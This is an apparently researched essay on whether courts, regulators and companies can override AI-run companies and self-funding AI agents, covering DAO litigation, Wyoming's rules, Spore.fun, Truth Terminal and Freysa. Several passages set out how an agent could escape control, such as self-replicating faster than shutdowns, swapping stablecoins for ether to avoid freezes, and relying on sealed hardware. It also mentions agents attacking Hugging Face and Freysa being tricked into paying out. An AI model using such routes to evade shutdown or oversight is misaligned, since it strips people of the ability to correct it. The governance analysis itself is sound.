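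Bayern had argued in 2015 that his construction added little to the danger, because a program could already do all this with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki gives three reasons why removing the collaborator makes things worse:

- A program may lack the sympathy that would make even a hardened criminal stop at some point.
- Nobody can deter it with prison, since no human being controls the company.
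- It can copy itself and form another company within hours, while a human partner is hard to find and harder to trust.

The first reason is the weakest, because it depends on how developers design the system, and human criminals can be ruthless too. The second is much stronger. When a company breaks the law, prosecutors can usually threaten somebody who made the decision, but here they would have only the founder. LoPucki thinks that a founder who set a general goal, such as maximising profit, might escape conviction for a crime the program chose later, because prosecutors could not prove that she intended it. They might have to settle for a lesser charge of recklessly launching the program.

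LoPucki had no such company to study, so all this is prediction. One reason to doubt it is that most criminals want to keep control of the money, and a founder who withdraws from Captioner can no longer take money from its account. LoPucki answers that she could program the company in advance to pay her its surplus, but those payments would give investigators a trail to follow.

### Competition for company registrations

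In 2015 Bayern wrote that legislatures could "easily amend" their LLC laws if they disliked the idea. LoPucki thinks they could not, because states compete for registrations. Fees and taxes from companies made up 27 per cent of Delaware's budget in 2004. A state that imposed new restrictions would lose some of this income and prevent almost nothing, because founders who wanted the forbidden feature would register in another state or country. LoPucki examined company law in eight foreign jurisdictions, including Germany, China and the Cayman Islands, and found it generally less welcoming. All eight required a company to have members or shareholders, but allowed those to be other companies.

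He proposes four changes:

- Governments would regulate advanced AI systems directly, by requiring certain safety features in the software and checking that developers had installed them.
- The law would prohibit software from controlling companies.
- Every company would have to disclose its beneficial owners, the human beings who ultimately own or control it.
- Countries would trace international payments automatically and in real time.

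Beyond these, he wants governments to stop competing to sell registrations at all. He doubts that any of it will happen in time.

The second change would be hard to enforce without the third, because officials could not tell which companies had no human behind them. The political scientist J. C. Sharman, whose work LoPucki cites, asked 54 firms in 22 countries to form a company for him without certified proof of who he was, and 17 were willing. A bill to make American companies disclose their owners had been before Congress for years, and LoPucki reported an estimate that it had a 1 per cent chance of passing. Congress passed a version in January 2021, and companies began reporting in 2024. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so an American LLC no longer had to report who controlled it.

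LoPucki was too pessimistic about Congress, which doesn't depend on registration fees and can bind all fifty states. His argument about competition is more convincing as an explanation of why Delaware or Nevada would not act alone. The exemption also shows how easily a later government can undo a national rule.

Bayern's 2019 essay mainly replies to Scherer. Bayern describes LoPucki's reaction as "honest horror" and leaves the overall benefits and dangers for another time. He does argue that abuse is a reason to act against the abuse, and points out that people have long used ordinary LLCs to hide who owns expensive property without anyone concluding that LLC statutes are absurd. But LoPucki's complaint is about enforcement, and a law against an abuse does little if nobody can find or punish the abuser. On the prospects for reform, Bayern has moved closer to his critic. He still says in the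 essay that legislatures could repeal the statutes, but in his short summary he writes that only "a fundamental overhaul of business law" would prevent companies of this kind.

Vermont recognised LLCs governed through blockchain technology in 2018, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. Laws that deny AI personhood may not affect Bayern's construction, because the legal person in it is the LLC, not the AI agent.

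### What a court could still do to Captioner

Suppose Captioner has no members, or Subline is its only member, and its agent is posting customers' unreleased videos. Bayern accepts that customers can sue the company and that the state can regulate or dissolve it. The rulings he cites all concern ordinary companies, and he expected no firm answers about companies run by software until such companies existed. But most of a court's powers over a company don't depend on who its members are.

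The customers could send their claim to Captioner's registered agent, a person or firm that every LLC must name to accept legal papers for it. Captioner would also have to hire a lawyer, since a company cannot represent itself in an American federal court. If the AI agent ignored the claim, the customers would win by default. Bayern suggests a founder could guard against this by keeping a lawyer on retainer.

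A court could then issue an injunction ordering Captioner to stop the uploads. It could fine Captioner for disobeying, but it would have nobody to send to prison. In federal courts an injunction also binds a company's agents and anybody who knowingly helps it to disobey, so a server company that kept hosting the videos after receiving a copy of the order could also be in contempt. If the customers won damages, they could collect them from Captioner's bank account and any other property within the court's reach. LoPucki concedes that any state can seize a company's property within its borders, wherever the company is registered.

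The court could also appoint a receiver, a person who takes over a company's property and, if necessary, runs its business. American courts often do this when regulators accuse a firm of fraud. A receiver would come closest to a full override of Captioner's agent. He could take down the videos, refund customers and hire somebody else to finish the subtitles without closing the company. The operating agreement could not prevent this, because his authority would come from the court. He would have difficulty if the agent withheld the passwords, because a judge can jail a human manager until she hands them over but cannot jail an agent.

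The lack of members matters most for dissolution. The model act lets a court dissolve an LLC that can no longer reasonably carry on its business under its operating agreement, but Bayern describes this as a remedy for a member who sues. If Captioner has no members, nobody can bring that suit. If Subline is the only member, the same agent decides whether to sue. Courts are reluctant to dissolve a company even when a member asks. A Delaware judge wrote in 2009 that the court grants dissolution "sparingly". A New York appeals court held in 2010 that deadlock justifies dissolution only if the company can no longer achieve its purpose under the operating agreement, whereas Captioner would be doing exactly what its agreement provides.

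A state can dissolve an LLC without being a member of it. Officials can do this when the LLC fails to pay its fees or file its reports, and an operating agreement cannot remove that power. An agent that paid and filed on time would avoid this, but Delaware also allows its attorney general to ask the Court of Chancery to cancel the registration of an LLC that has abused its powers. The court can then appoint a receiver to wind the company up. If Captioner were a Delaware LLC, it would have no immunity, in Hohfeld's sense, from the state.

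Captioner would be immune from dissolution by Ohio, because courts have held that only the state of registration can dissolve a company. Ohio's attorney general would have to persuade the attorney general of Delaware, where Captioner is registered, to act. Ohio could still enforce its own laws against Captioner and seize its property in the state.

A dissolved company also continues to exist during its winding-up, which can take years. Bayern suggests that software might stay in charge during that time. To prevent this, a court would have to put a person in control of the winding-up from the beginning.

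Speed may be a greater obstacle than any of these rules. LoPucki notes that a company can transfer its assets to a new one in another state and then dissolve itself. If copies of the business already exist in three places, closing one has no effect on the other two. Creditors can ask a court to reverse a transfer meant to cheat them, but they first have to find the assets. Human fraudsters do the same, but they also have to keep themselves out of the courts' reach.

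Bayern doubts that courts would often have reason to intervene. In his example, an LLC run by a robot buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover who controls the owner. They dislike living next to a robot, but the company has done them no legal wrong, and undoing the sale would give the seller a windfall. He is probably right about the neighbours. Captioner's customers, however, can sue because it published their videos, and they can do so without asking the court to decide whether an LLC needs members. They might prefer not to raise that question, since they want the company to exist long enough to pay them.

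## Blockchain organisations in court

No court is known to have ruled on a company like Captioner whose founder has left it to an AI agent. But courts and regulators have dealt with several decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) whose supporters said that nobody controlled them. A DAO is a group that people govern through programs on a blockchain, usually by voting. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers hold in identical copies, so that no single owner can alter it. Unlike organisations run by AI agents, most DAOs have human voters and programs that follow fixed rules. Even so, lawyers for DAOs have already tried the defence that an AI organisation would probably use.

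### Changeable and unchangeable contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out transactions by fixed rules. It might hold $1 million in cryptocurrency and release a payment when 60 per cent of the voters approve it. On Ethereum, the blockchain involved in most of these cases, thousands of computers run the same program, so switching one off does not stop it.

Developers cannot normally edit a smart contract after publishing it, but they can design it so that somebody can pause it or replace its code. That power may belong to the DAO's voters or to whoever holds an administrator key, which is a secret code that authorises changes. A thief who steals the key can use it to take users' money. If nobody has the power to change the contract, its mistakes cannot be repaired.

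### The DAO and the change to Ethereum

The first famous case concerned an investment fund called The DAO. In the spring of 2016 people paid about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $150 million, for tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund. The German start-up Slock.it had created the fund, and its published terms gave the code priority over any description of it in ordinary language.

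According to LexBlog, a hacker exploited a flaw in the code on 17 June 2016 and took roughly a third of the money. The program paid out withdrawals before recording them, which let the attacker repeat the same withdrawal many times. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker said the ether was a legitimate reward because the code had allowed it.

The code also prevented the attacker from moving the ether elsewhere for about four weeks. Slock.it's founders and other Ethereum developers used that time to prepare a "hard fork", a change to the rules of Ethereum itself. The fork moved the stolen ether to a recovery address, where holders of DAO tokens could exchange them for their original money. Most of the people running Ethereum's computers adopted the change on 20 July. Others refused and kept running the old version as a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic, where the theft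 was not reversed.

No court or regulator ordered any of this. The people who ran the network overrode a program that was supposed to be beyond anyone's control. They could do this because a blockchain can be changed if the people running it agree to run different software. But the method is slow, it affects everyone on the network, and users rarely agree to it. In November 2017 somebody disabled a program that hundreds of Ethereum wallets depended on, locking up more than 500,000 ether. The owners asked for a similar override to recover the ether, but did not get one.

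The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, published its report on The DAO in July 2017. It had to decide whether the buyers depended on other people's efforts for their profits, which is part of the American test for a security. JD Supra's *SEC Report on ICOs and Token Sales* explains that the SEC regarded the work of Slock.it, its founders and the "curators" as essential management. Slock.it had chosen the curators to vet proposals before the token holders could vote on them. The SEC concluded that the tokens were securities but did not charge anyone.

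Varma, a finance professor, objected on his blog that the SEC had exaggerated the curators' control. Token holders who disliked a curator could split off into a new "child" DAO with a different one, and the attacker had used this procedure. He was right that the report underplayed this option. But leaving with one's own share is not an override, because it does not stop the original organisation.

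### Serving papers on Ooki DAO

Ooki DAO began as bZeroX, an American LLC run by Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner. Its software, the bZx Protocol, let people trade cryptocurrencies with borrowed money, and the company held administrator keys that allowed it to pause trading or change the contracts. In August 2021 it transferred control to a DAO whose token holders would make decisions by vote. According to the regulator's complaint, Kistner had told token holders that giving everything to the community would leave the founders unable to do anything when regulators asked them to comply.

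The regulator was the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American derivatives markets. On 22 September 2022, it settled with bZeroX and its founders and sued the DAO (Drylewski, Levi and Michael, 2022, *CFTC Settles Claims Against Founders of a Decentralized Protocol*). The founders and their company agreed to pay $250,000. The settlement also treated the two founders as members of the DAO, responsible for its actions, because they had voted with their tokens.

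A claimant normally has to deliver court papers to the defendant, but Ooki DAO had no office or registered agent. The CFTC put the papers into the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Judge William Orrick at first accepted this and held that the CFTC had served the DAO on the day it posted the papers, according to The Block's *Judge allows CFTC to serve Ooki DAO members through help chat box* (2022).

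Four outside groups, including the venture capital firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, asked the judge to reconsider. According to Willkie's *CFTC Brings First-of-Its-Kind Lawsuit Against a Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (2023), after a hearing in December he found that the DAO knew about the case but told the CFTC to serve at least one token holder as well, naming Bean and Kistner. On 20 December he ruled that the CFTC had served the DAO properly and could sue it as an unincorporated association, a category that covers many clubs and other unregistered groups.

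Nobody came to court to defend Ooki DAO, so the CFTC won by default in June 2023. In a statement the next day, the CFTC (2023) listed the results:

- The DAO had to pay a penalty of $643,542.
- It could never again trade in the markets that the CFTC regulates or register with it.
- It had to shut down its website, and so did any company that hosted the site or registered its domain name.

The judge also held that a DAO is a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act. The holding applies only to that statute, and it gave Ooki DAO duties and a penalty but none of the benefits of being a company. This outcome fits Kurki's view that legal personhood can consist of burdens alone.

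The last of the three orders was the easiest to enforce, because hosting companies have addresses and obey courts. But Katten's *No Exemption for DAO from Commodity Exchange Act and CFTC Regulations* notes that the order closed the website through which people reached the Ooki Protocol. A web host cannot delete smart contracts from Ethereum, so anyone able to send the contracts instructions without the website could have kept using them unless the token holders voted to pause them. Most customers need a website, so closing one can ruin a business while its software is still running. The penalty was harder to enforce, because no bank controls money that a DAO keeps in smart contracts.

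The judgment is weaker as a precedent than it looks, because the judge heard only one side on the final ruling. The CFTC's definition of the DAO as an association of the token holders who had voted was also controversial. Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, dissented partly because this would penalise people for taking part in governance. Her objection applies to override too, because token holders override a DAO by voting, and cautious holders will not vote to change or stop it if that makes them responsible for it.

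### Token holders as partners

When two or more people carry on a business for profit as co-owners without registering it, American law generally treats them as a partnership, whether or not they meant to form one. Each partner is personally liable for all of the partnership's debts. An investor with $500 of tokens in a DAO that owes $2 million could therefore, in principle, have to pay the whole sum and then try to recover the other partners' shares from them.

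In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California applied this rule to Ooki DAO's predecessor. In November 2021 a thief tricked a bZx developer into opening a malicious file, stole his administrator keys and took about $55 million in cryptocurrency. Those keys still controlled the contracts on two smaller blockchains. The Ethereum version, which the company had already handed over to the DAO, was not affected. Nineteen users sued the founders, their companies and two investors in the DAO for negligence, arguing that all of them were partners.

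In March 2023 the judge allowed the main claim to go ahead because the users' allegations were enough to suggest a partnership. They had alleged that token holders could vote on how to run the business and could share out the money in its treasury. Handing the business to the DAO did not help the founders. *Court considers possible liability for DAO governance token holders* (Higgins and Bacina, 2023) reports that the judge repeatedly cited a founder's words about the transfer as evidence of an attempt to avoid American law.

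*Samuels v. Lido DAO* extended the argument to large investors. Lido lets people earn rewards for locking up ether to help run Ethereum. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange, lost money on them and claimed they were unregistered securities. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025), he sued the DAO and four venture capital firms, although he had not bought the tokens from any of them.

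In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the defence that Lido DAO could not be sued because it was only software (midpage, *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, 2024). Lido had a staff of about 70, according to The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions*, and a company called Dolphin CL had hired lawyers to appear "with respect" to it. The judge held that the plaintiff, Samuels, had plausibly described a partnership that included Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly. He dismissed the claim against a fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because the complaint did not contain enough about its role.

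The judges in this case and the bZx case were deciding whether the claims could proceed, and neither ordered any software to stop. At that stage a court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so it overstates both rulings to say, as The Defiant did of this one, that the court "found" the firms to be general partners.

Partnership law would apply to some AI organisations. If Captioner had never registered as a company and had sold voting tokens to a hundred investors, its customers could argue that the investors were partners and sue the richest of them. That risk would give the investors a strong reason to monitor the agent. But a partnership needs at least two partners who are legal persons. If the founder had launched the agent alone and then abandoned it, there would be no partners to sue, though the customers could still sue her for her own conduct.

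### Tornado Cash

The strongest claim that nobody is in control concerns Tornado Cash, a "mixer" on Ethereum. Users pay cryptocurrency into a common pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different address, which hides the connection between the deposit and the withdrawal. Some users want privacy for lawful reasons, but thieves use it too, and the American government says that North Korean hackers used it to launder hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to change the main contracts.

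In August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, prohibited Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash. The sanctions also covered its website address and a list of associated cryptocurrency addresses, according to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024). Companies obeyed quickly. Circle, which issues a digital currency pegged to the dollar, froze about $75,000 of it at the listed addresses. Tornado Cash's contracts kept working for anyone who ignored the ban.

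Six users sued over the sanctions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main statute behind the sanctions, lets the president block "property" in which foreigners have an interest, and the users argued that an unchangeable contract is not property. They lost in the district court but won on appeal. *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, by Levin, McDonald and colleagues, reports that the Fifth Circuit held in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* on 26 November 2024 that the statute did not cover these contracts.

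The court reasoned that property must be capable of being owned. 600 Camp's *What is “property”?* (2024) explains that nobody could change or remove the contracts, so nobody, including their creators, could own or control them. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* adds that nobody could exclude anyone else from using them. The court also observed that the sanctions did not keep North Korean hackers away from their money.

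This result is awkward for the idea that AI systems are easier to control if the law treats them as things, because that idea assumes that a thing has an owner. The developers of Tornado Cash had made a thing with no owner, and the Treasury lost its power over it for that reason. In Hohfeld's terms, the contracts had something like an immunity, but only against one department acting under one kind of statute. The judges accepted that the law might have a gap, like the one in the Firearms Act that once helped the Bates family on Sealand, and left it to Congress to fill.

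BCLP points out that the ruling may not help most DAOs, because they keep some control over their services. An AI organisation would have the same difficulty. A mixer can repeat one operation for ever, but a business like Captioner has to change its prices, suppliers and software. Even AI agents that hold their own cryptocurrency need computers to run on. A court may be able to reach the parts of such a business that somebody can change.

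The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, but the Department of Justice continued to prosecute Roman Storm, one of the developers. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* sets out the three charges:

| Charge of conspiracy | What the government alleged | Result in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| To launder money | Storm knowingly helped criminals to hide over $1 billion | The jury could not agree |
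| To operate an unlicensed money transmitting business | The service moved customers' money without the licence it needed | Guilty |
| To violate sanctions | Storm kept Tornado Cash going after the Treasury had sanctioned it | The jury could not agree |

In 2026 prosecutors asked to retry Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm on the two undecided charges, starting between 5 and 12 October. Those charges carry up to 40 years in prison, and his conviction carries up to five more, according to CryptoPotato's *DOJ Pushes for Retrial of Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm*. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction for lack of evidence, and Protos wrote that a ruling might come as early as April.

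Storm argues that he only wrote code, for a protocol he does not control. Prosecutors focused on what he could still control, mainly the website most customers used, and argued that he could have added checks there. A Dutch court went further in May 2024, when it convicted another developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. It held him responsible for designing and launching a service that worked as he intended. He appealed.

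If courts adopt the Dutch approach, a founder could not escape punishment for an AI organisation by making it impossible to stop. The threat of prison might deter her from launching it, but would not stop an organisation that already exists. Tornado Cash's contracts continued to operate throughout the sanctions, arrests and trials.

### Wyoming's override rules

Wyoming has tried to prevent this problem by letting a DAO register as a kind of LLC, which gives its members limited liability. It was one of the first American states to do so. After the rulings on bZx and Lido, this protection is important to anyone who holds a DAO's tokens.

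The original law, the *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement*, took effect in July 2021 and recognised "algorithmically managed" DAOs, whose only manager could be a smart contract. Eight months later, the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) abolished that category and strengthened the rules on human control.

| | Law of July 2021 | Law since March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
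| Management | By the members or by a smart contract alone | By the members, or by the members together with smart contracts |
| Contracts that can be updated | Compulsory for algorithmically managed DAOs | Compulsory for every smart contract a DAO uses |
| No human being in control | No rule | The DAO must dissolve |
| All members have withdrawn | No specific rule | The DAO must dissolve |
| Unlawful purpose | The secretary of state could order dissolution | Any "interested party" can ask a court for dissolution |

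Both override rules are still in force. Counsel Stack's *Wyo. Stat. Ann. § 17-31-109* (2026) gives the current requirement that smart contracts "shall be capable of being updated, modified or otherwise upgraded". A DAO that used unchangeable contracts like Tornado Cash's would break this rule from the start. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyo. Stat. § 17-31-114* (2021) covers dissolution and applies when a DAO is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person" (a human being).

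Suppose the founder registers Captioner as a Wyoming DAO and then withdraws, as in Bayern's construction. This would create two grounds for dissolution, because Captioner would have no members and no human would control it. Making Captioner and Subline members of each other would remove only the first. A customer whose video the agent had leaked could ask a court to dissolve Captioner without waiting for the attorney general, if the judge accepted him as an interested party. If the judge found that no human was in control, the court would have to dissolve Captioner.

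The law doesn't define "control", so a founder might argue that one person with a single vote is enough, even if that person never votes. It also doesn't specify who must be able to update the contracts, or how quickly. A contract that needs a near-unanimous vote to change would probably comply, though it would give people no more control than Bayern's LLC with 1,000 members. Lawmakers elsewhere face the same drafting problem, including in Argentina, whose bill for automated companies has a chapter on DAOs.

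The DAO itself is supposed to file the statement that begins dissolution, which an agent pursuing its own business might not do. A court can order it instead, but dissolution ends only the legal entity, and somebody with the right key or enough votes still has to stop the software. The requirement that contracts be changeable makes this possible, but it doesn't help a court find that person.

The most serious limit is that the rules apply only to companies that choose to become DAOs, and the law expressly leaves other Wyoming LLCs unchanged. A founder who wanted to put Captioner beyond human control could register it as an ordinary LLC, in Wyoming or elsewhere, and let its agent run on private servers. Neither the smart contract rule nor the human control rule would then apply.

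## AI agents that hold their own money and keys

Wyoming's rules do not apply at all to an AI agent that has a cryptocurrency wallet and no legal form. In practice a wallet belongs to whoever has its private key, and software can store a key as easily as a person can. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, treat ownership of these keys as part of what makes an agent "self-sovereign". Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set a higher standard, with four properties:

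- **Operational independence.** The agent does its work without people supervising it as it goes.
- **Resource autonomy.** It obtains and spends enough money to keep running without a human sponsor.
- **Persistence.** It can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability.** It can change its methods and tools when circumstances change.

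They know of no agent that has all four. Existing agents have shown the first to varying degrees and part of the second, but very little of the other two. A wallet alone doesn't provide the second. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that an agent with a wallet still depends on models and servers that their operators can shut down.

Qu and colleagues arrange the properties in four levels. At level 1, a sponsor pays the agent's bills and can stop it by revoking its passwords. An agent reaches level 2 when its expected income covers its operating costs (E[R] ≥ C_op), which include computing, outside tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. If Captioner's agent earned £900 a month and spent £700, it would reach level 2. But its server company could still stop it by closing its account, however much money it had.

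A level 3 agent overcomes this by copying itself, and it survives if it can start new copies faster than people can shut them down. If hosting companies shut down ten copies a week and the agent started only six, it would eventually disappear. A level 4 agent can also rewrite its own methods. The OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 did not try to reach level 3, since they neither copied their own models nor looked for replacement computers, as Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* notes.

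AI agents have struggled to earn money. Qu and colleagues mention a developer whose agent published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post before costs. They also cite a 2025 test in which an agent called Manus succeeded on 2.5 per cent of real freelance projects. AI systems have improved greatly since, so that figure is probably out of date.

### Spore.fun

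The best-documented attempt at a self-funding agent is Spore.fun, an experiment launched on 25 December 2024. Marvin Tong ran it with the team at Phala Network, which rents out computing power. Each Spore.fun agent was a language model with a memory, a wallet and an account on the social network X. It ran in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip that hides a program and its keys even from the machine's owner.

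An agent first issued a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly to speculate, and paid Phala's rental fees from the proceeds. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create copies of itself with slightly different settings. If the coin didn't reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent had to delete itself.

For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the experiment between January and April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced the agents' transactions and held two interviews with the developers. They counted 13 descendants over four generations. By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still running. It had $114,072.45 in its wallet, and its coin had a market value of $1.1 million.

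The agents therefore paid for their own computing, which most agents have not managed to do. But their income came from people gambling on meme coins rather than from customers, and it was fragile. Automated traders called snipers bought up new agents' coins as soon as the coins appeared, which left the agents too little money to survive. The developers, not the agents, solved this by rewriting the launch procedure twice. Hostile users also found that if they kept repeating an insult to an agent, the insult filled its memory and the agent began repeating it.

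People could influence how the agents evolved, although Phala advertises that they evolve "without human intervention". The developers made repairs, and *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reports that people who held a parent agent's coin could vote on the character of its offspring. One agent, Adam, posted that it wanted no "human-interaction features" in its descendants, while its sibling Eve, which had identical code, welcomed suggestions from people. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to what the two had stored in memory from social media and see no conscious intent in it. Adam's post is therefore poor evidence that an AI system wants independence from people.

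The most important question is whether anyone could switch off Spore.fun's agents. Hu and Rong wrote in 2025 that the developers had a "kill switch" and could terminate any agent at will. In *Sovereign Agents* and *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, both from 2026, they wrote that even the people who deployed the agents could not terminate them. The 2025 account deserves more weight because it draws on interviews with the developers, and *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* cites that account as its source on Spore.fun. By that account, Spore.fun had reached level 2 at most, and its developers could override it completely.

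### Truth Terminal and Freysa

Truth Terminal is a more famous but less independent agent. Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher, built the chatbot from an open model and let it post on X. In 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin there. That October a coin called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, made it what some called the first AI millionaire. *Spore in the Wild* states that Truth Terminal issued the coin. But according to the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, cryptocurrency traders created GOAT in response to the chatbot's posts. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* adds that Ayrey and Truth Terminal received their coins as gifts.

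Ayrey told CIP that he selected among the model's branches of text and steered it towards the more original ones. Blockworks guessed that he had also nudged it towards Andreessen. Ayrey credited the bot with creating a website for GOAT and helping to register its domain name, but Protos' *Crypto's most popular AI 'bot' Truth Terminal can't launch its own website* reports that it did neither. He also controlled the money. *Andy Ayrey*, an entry in the cryptocurrency encyclopedia IQ.wiki, quotes a post in which he says that he manages the wallet and will transfer it to a legal entity. Truth Terminal attracted money and influenced what people did with their own, but a court seeking its assets could have sent an order to Ayrey.

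Freysa, an agent in a game that began in November 2024, had more control over less money. It was instructed never to release a prize fund, and players paid to send it messages trying to persuade it to do so. On the 482nd attempt, a player tricked it into paying out about $47,000. Hu and Rong call Freysa sovereign within this narrow area, because people could override its decisions only by persuading it. That describes the players' position better than that of the developers, who had written the instructions and chosen how the game would end. The game also shows that an agent can be tricked into giving away its money even if nobody is supposed to overrule it.

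### Computing companies, model developers and chip makers

There may be no single party that can stop a self-sovereign agent, because its software, keys and money can depend on many companies and machines, none of which controls the others. Several of those companies can still obey a court, and the agents observed so far would have struggled to keep running if even one or two companies had cut them off.

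The host, the company that owns the computer, has the most direct control over an agent. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong argue that a host cannot be held responsible for a sealed program because it cannot see what the program does. But the host can still turn the machine off without knowing what is on it, because sealed hardware protects only the program's secrets, not its supply of electricity. It is harder to find the right machine, and then to find any copies before they replace it.

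As with Captioner, a model's developer can cut the agent off only if the developer hosts the model. Qu and colleagues note that some computing and AI companies already accept cryptocurrency, which lets an agent pay them without a bank. They suggest that governments and companies watch for unusual patterns of automated computer rental. Requiring hosting companies to verify their customers' identities would also help, but an agent could look for a host in a country without such a rule.

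Chip makers and cloud companies have a less obvious form of control, because outsiders rely on them to certify that a sealed program is running on genuine hardware. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, objects that customers of big cloud companies have to trust the company's signature instead of checking the hardware claim themselves. If a court ordered the company to withdraw its certificate, the agent could keep running, but its customers would lose their proof that nobody was tampering with it.

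The sealed hardware is also less secure than promoters of these agents suggest. In October 2025 American researchers published an attack called WireTap, which extracts secret keys from one type of Intel's sealed hardware using physical access to the server and about $1,000 of equipment. They showed that it threatened Phala's network, among others. Police with a warrant for the right server might therefore be able to recover an agent's keys and take control of its money. Chip makers will presumably try to close such gaps, so governments cannot rely on this method for long.

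### Freezing an agent's money

Many people and programs hold stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that usually track the dollar. The companies that issue the largest ones can block any address without its key, as Circle did after the sanctions on Tornado Cash. In November 2023 a larger issuer, Tether, announced that it had frozen about $225 million in wallets that investigators had linked to a human-trafficking and fraud ring in South East Asia. In June 2025 American prosecutors asked a court to let the government take the money to repay victims.

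No issuer is publicly known to have frozen an AI agent's own wallet, but a freeze would work in the same way, because it doesn't require the owner to cooperate or to be a person. If Tether froze the coins in which an agent kept its savings, the agent could be unable to pay for its server.

Ether and bitcoin would escape such a freeze because they have no issuer. In February 2025 hackers working for North Korea stole about $1.4 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit. Two months later Bybit's chief executive said less than 4 per cent of it was frozen and about 28 per cent was no longer traceable. An agent could copy the hackers and exchange its stablecoins for ether as soon as it detected an investigation. Tether's freeze followed a months-long investigation, which would be far too slow against an agent that moved its money every day.

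*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino, 2025) argues that agents with cryptocurrency create kinds of harm that agents with ordinary money do not. These cases support that claim much more for ether than for stablecoins, because an issuer can freeze stablecoins as readily as a bank can freeze an account.

An agent that holds only ether still has to pay its bills. Exchanges that follow anti-money-laundering rules check their customers' identities and can refuse coins from a suspicious address. If they refuse, the agent can use only suppliers that accept ether directly, and it risks ether's price halving before the next bill. These obstacles could bankrupt a weak business without anyone switching it off. But Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a piece of speculative fiction in the form of a technical standard, point out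 that bankruptcy need not be permanent, because anyone could revive the agent by adding money to its wallet. To prevent this, a court would have to ensure that somebody also deleted the software.

### Websites and social networks

Many agents also need an audience. X limits each account to 2,400 posts a day, requires a verified phone number from users of its paid developer tools, and bans accounts it considers inauthentic. The original Spore.fun agent averaged about 140 posts a day, well within the limit, but if X had banned it, the agent could not easily have replaced the platform. Losing one account could ruin an agent whose income depends on publicity for a meme coin.

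X used this power in June 2025 to suspend the accounts of Pump.fun, the website where Spore.fun's agents issued their coins, and ElizaOS, the project that supplied their software. Pump.fun was back on X within days. The company behind ElizaOS sued X that August, claiming that X had shut it out to protect its own AI business. No court had ordered the suspensions, and they did not stop anyone's software or freeze any coins. They show how much power a private company has over such agents, and that it may use that power for its own reasons.

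Captioner would suffer badly if it lost its website, as Ooki DAO did, but the same loss would do little to an agent that traded on a blockchain and had no customers.

### The people who launched it or profit from it

In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong distinguish between two problems that people often treat as one. In an "accountability gap", nobody can identify a person to hold responsible. In an "incapacitation gap", the responsible person is known but cannot change or stop the system, as with the developers of Tornado Cash. Spore.fun and Truth Terminal had neither problem, because their creators gave interviews under their own names and still had control.

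Most developers will probably want to keep some control because they want to be paid. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that makes copies of itself. The copies can keep all their earnings, share a wallet with the developer, or keep separate wallets and pay the developer part of any surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. A shared wallet lets the developer cut off the agent's funds by withdrawing the money. Regular payments of surplus give her less control, and investigators can trace them to her. LoPucki's plan for a founder's income had the same weakness.

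Qu and colleagues want courts to be able to seize an agent's funds and to hold liable anyone who "materially" helped to deploy it or benefited from it, especially if they left out required safeguards. This would reach the founder who takes a monthly payment and perhaps a host that ignores a court order, but not somebody who releases an agent anonymously as an experiment and makes no money from it. Qu and colleagues admit that the threat of liability may not deter people with ideological or malicious motives.

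*What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* (Benedict, 2025) proposes that AI-run organisations that hold assets or trade should keep records that outsiders can audit, and that regulators should have a kill switch for any that threatens financial markets. Developers would have to build in both measures before launch, so they would work best on firms that intend to obey the law. They could still be useful against other agents if banks, exchanges and hosting companies refused to serve any agent that lacked them.

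Even when a court can reach an agent's money, there may be no defendant. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could give a self-sovereign agent limited legal personality and require it to carry insurance or post a bond. They would also keep its developers liable, so that developers could not use the agent to avoid responsibility.

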